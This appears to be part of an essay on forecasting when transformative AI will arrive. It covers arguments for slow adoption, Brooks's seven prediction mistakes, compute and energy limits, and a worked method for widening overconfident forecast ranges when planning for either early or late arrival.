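Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the transformation will take decades even if AI's abilities improve quickly. Companies have to turn a new method into products, customers have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change their rules. These steps take longer than developing software, especially where mistakes can kill people. Like Rosenberg, they point to the slow electrification of factories.

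Radiology and driverless cars support them so far. AI companies' revenue counts against them because it grew much faster than forecasters expected, though a business can spend a lot on AI without reorganising its work. AI research is the exception that matters most to Patel and Kokotajlo, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers or regulators. But even if there were a superhuman AI researcher in 2028, the rest of the economy could still change slowly. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "transformative" refers to what AI can do or to its effect on the world.

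Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Eli Goldfine, a podcaster, argued similarly in the debate *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* that there are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate. His opponent, Liron Shapira, answered that one could say this about anything. That goes too far, since insurers can calculate the rate of house fires from past fires. But a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

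Brooks (2017) listed seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI and robotics. One is to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The American military planned GPS to guide bombs and nearly cancelled it several times, but it now times electricity grids and tracks lorries. Another mistake is to treat future AI as magic. If nobody knows how a machine would work, nobody knows its limits, and its defenders can answer any objection by saying that it will be more powerful than the critic imagines. A third is to assume that a machine that performs one task well has the general competence a person would need to do the same task.

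Brooks's warning about magic still applies to some arguments about superintelligence, and his warning about competence applies to the gap between METR's tests and work inside OpenAI. But his evidence has dated badly. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student with one month of lessons, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. His remarks about robots have held up better. He mocked a prediction that robots would replace 95% of American grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years, and nine years later people still do nearly all of that work.

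### What could turn out like the tube

All these forecasts hold something fixed, including the ones that expect slow change.

| Forecast | Held fixed | Could make it too late | Could make it too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | How machines learn | A method that needs far less training | Skills that today's kind of training never produces |
| METR's line | The doubling time | AI speeding up its own development | Work whose results no program can check |
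| *AI 2027* | Strong feedback and no deliberate pause | Feedback stronger than assumed | Too few chips, or a pause |
| Slow adoption | The pace at which organisations change | AI companies doing the work themselves | Public resistance, stricter rules |

The most obvious candidate is the need for ever larger training runs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Some of that growth was easy because factories already made huge numbers of graphics chips and could switch to AI. If the largest data centre, which has about 1 gigawatt of computing hardware, grew a thousandfold with the same chips, it would need about 1,000 gigawatts, or about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

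This repeats McCulloch's calculation and has the same weakness, because better chips would reduce the power needed and better methods of learning might reduce it far more. A brain that runs on about 17 watts uses roughly 3 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, which the same data centre uses in about ten seconds. So physics does not require training on today's scale. But engineers have known about the brain's efficiency since 1949, and knowing about it doesn't show them how to train on a smaller scale.

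A deliberate slowdown is harder to model. Lifland and colleagues exclude one from their forecast, although Infobae reports that the head of Anthropic has called for a slower pace. As with nuclear power in France and Italy, the outcome may depend on political decisions that forecasters can't predict by measuring the technology.

### Widening a forecast

Forecasters can allow for unknown failures of this kind by widening their ranges. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone gives an 80% range of 2029 to 2045 for transformative AI, with a median of 2033. That means a 10% chance within two years, 50% within six and 90% within eighteen. The wait triples at each step, so it is convenient to assume that its logarithm follows a normal distribution.

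Suppose that ranges stated with 80% confidence have contained the truth only half the time. This is pessimistic but not absurd, since two of the four results in Steinhardt's first contest fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecaster should then treat 2029 to 2045 as a 50% range. In a normal distribution, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so the new 80% range must be 1.9 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The factor of three on either side of the median becomes 3^1.9, or about eight. With a median of six years, the new 80% range runs from nine months to 48 years.

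| | As stated | If such ranges are right 65% of the time | If they are right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 2029 to 2045 | 2028 to 2054 | Late 2027 to 2075 |
| Before 2028 | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Before 2029 | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 2045 or later | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 2077 or later | 1% | 4% | 10% |

In this example, the chance of arrival within two years rises as much as the chance of waiting more than eighteen. But the range stretches by thirty years at the late end and only about fifteen months at the early end, so someone who looks only at the dates will wrongly think that humility favours a late arrival.

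The size of the correction is a judgement, because too few forecasts of transformative AI have resolved to measure how overconfident they are. The 14% for 2027 is probably too high, since people who can examine today's systems know more about the next twelve months than about the next fifty years. The table also leaves out the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. A forecaster who gives that a 10% chance would multiply every probability by 0.9 and add the missing 10% to the last two rows.

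### Planning without a date

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects plans that work only if superintelligence arrives after 2027, as well as plans that assume it will arrive in 2027 and have no fallback. He puts the chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, so he wants plans to allow for either case.

Under the widened forecast, a safety measure that takes two years to prepare has a 25% chance of coming too late even if work begins immediately, so waiting for certainty is risky. There is also at least a 25% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2045, so people should keep saving for retirement. Measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as better security at AI companies or inspectors who understand the models, should come before measures that help only if one forecast is right.

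Planners can also decide in advance which measurements would change their minds. If the length of tasks that AI completes reliably inside companies starts to grow as fast as METR's trend line, Naam's objection will weaken. If research keeps accelerating while the supply of chips grows no faster than before, Erdil should raise his 20% estimate. If output and employment hardly change for several years after AI can do most office work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about adoption. OpenAI argues that AI companies should be required to publicly report how much AI is speeding up their research. After the cuts to METR's report, Cotra asked for far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones.

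Forecasts based on such measurements need frequent revision, and the AI Futures Project now tries to publish new ones every quarter. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should move them now, so if each forecast uses everything known at the time, revisions should go in both directions. Kokotajlo's have done so, while Cotra's published dates have mostly moved earlier. Erdil's median for machines that could do nearly all remote work was forty years away in 2023, and Erdil's median for full automation is now about fourteen years away. Revisions by a few forecasters reacting to the same news are weak evidence, but a long run of them in one direction suggests that each was too small.
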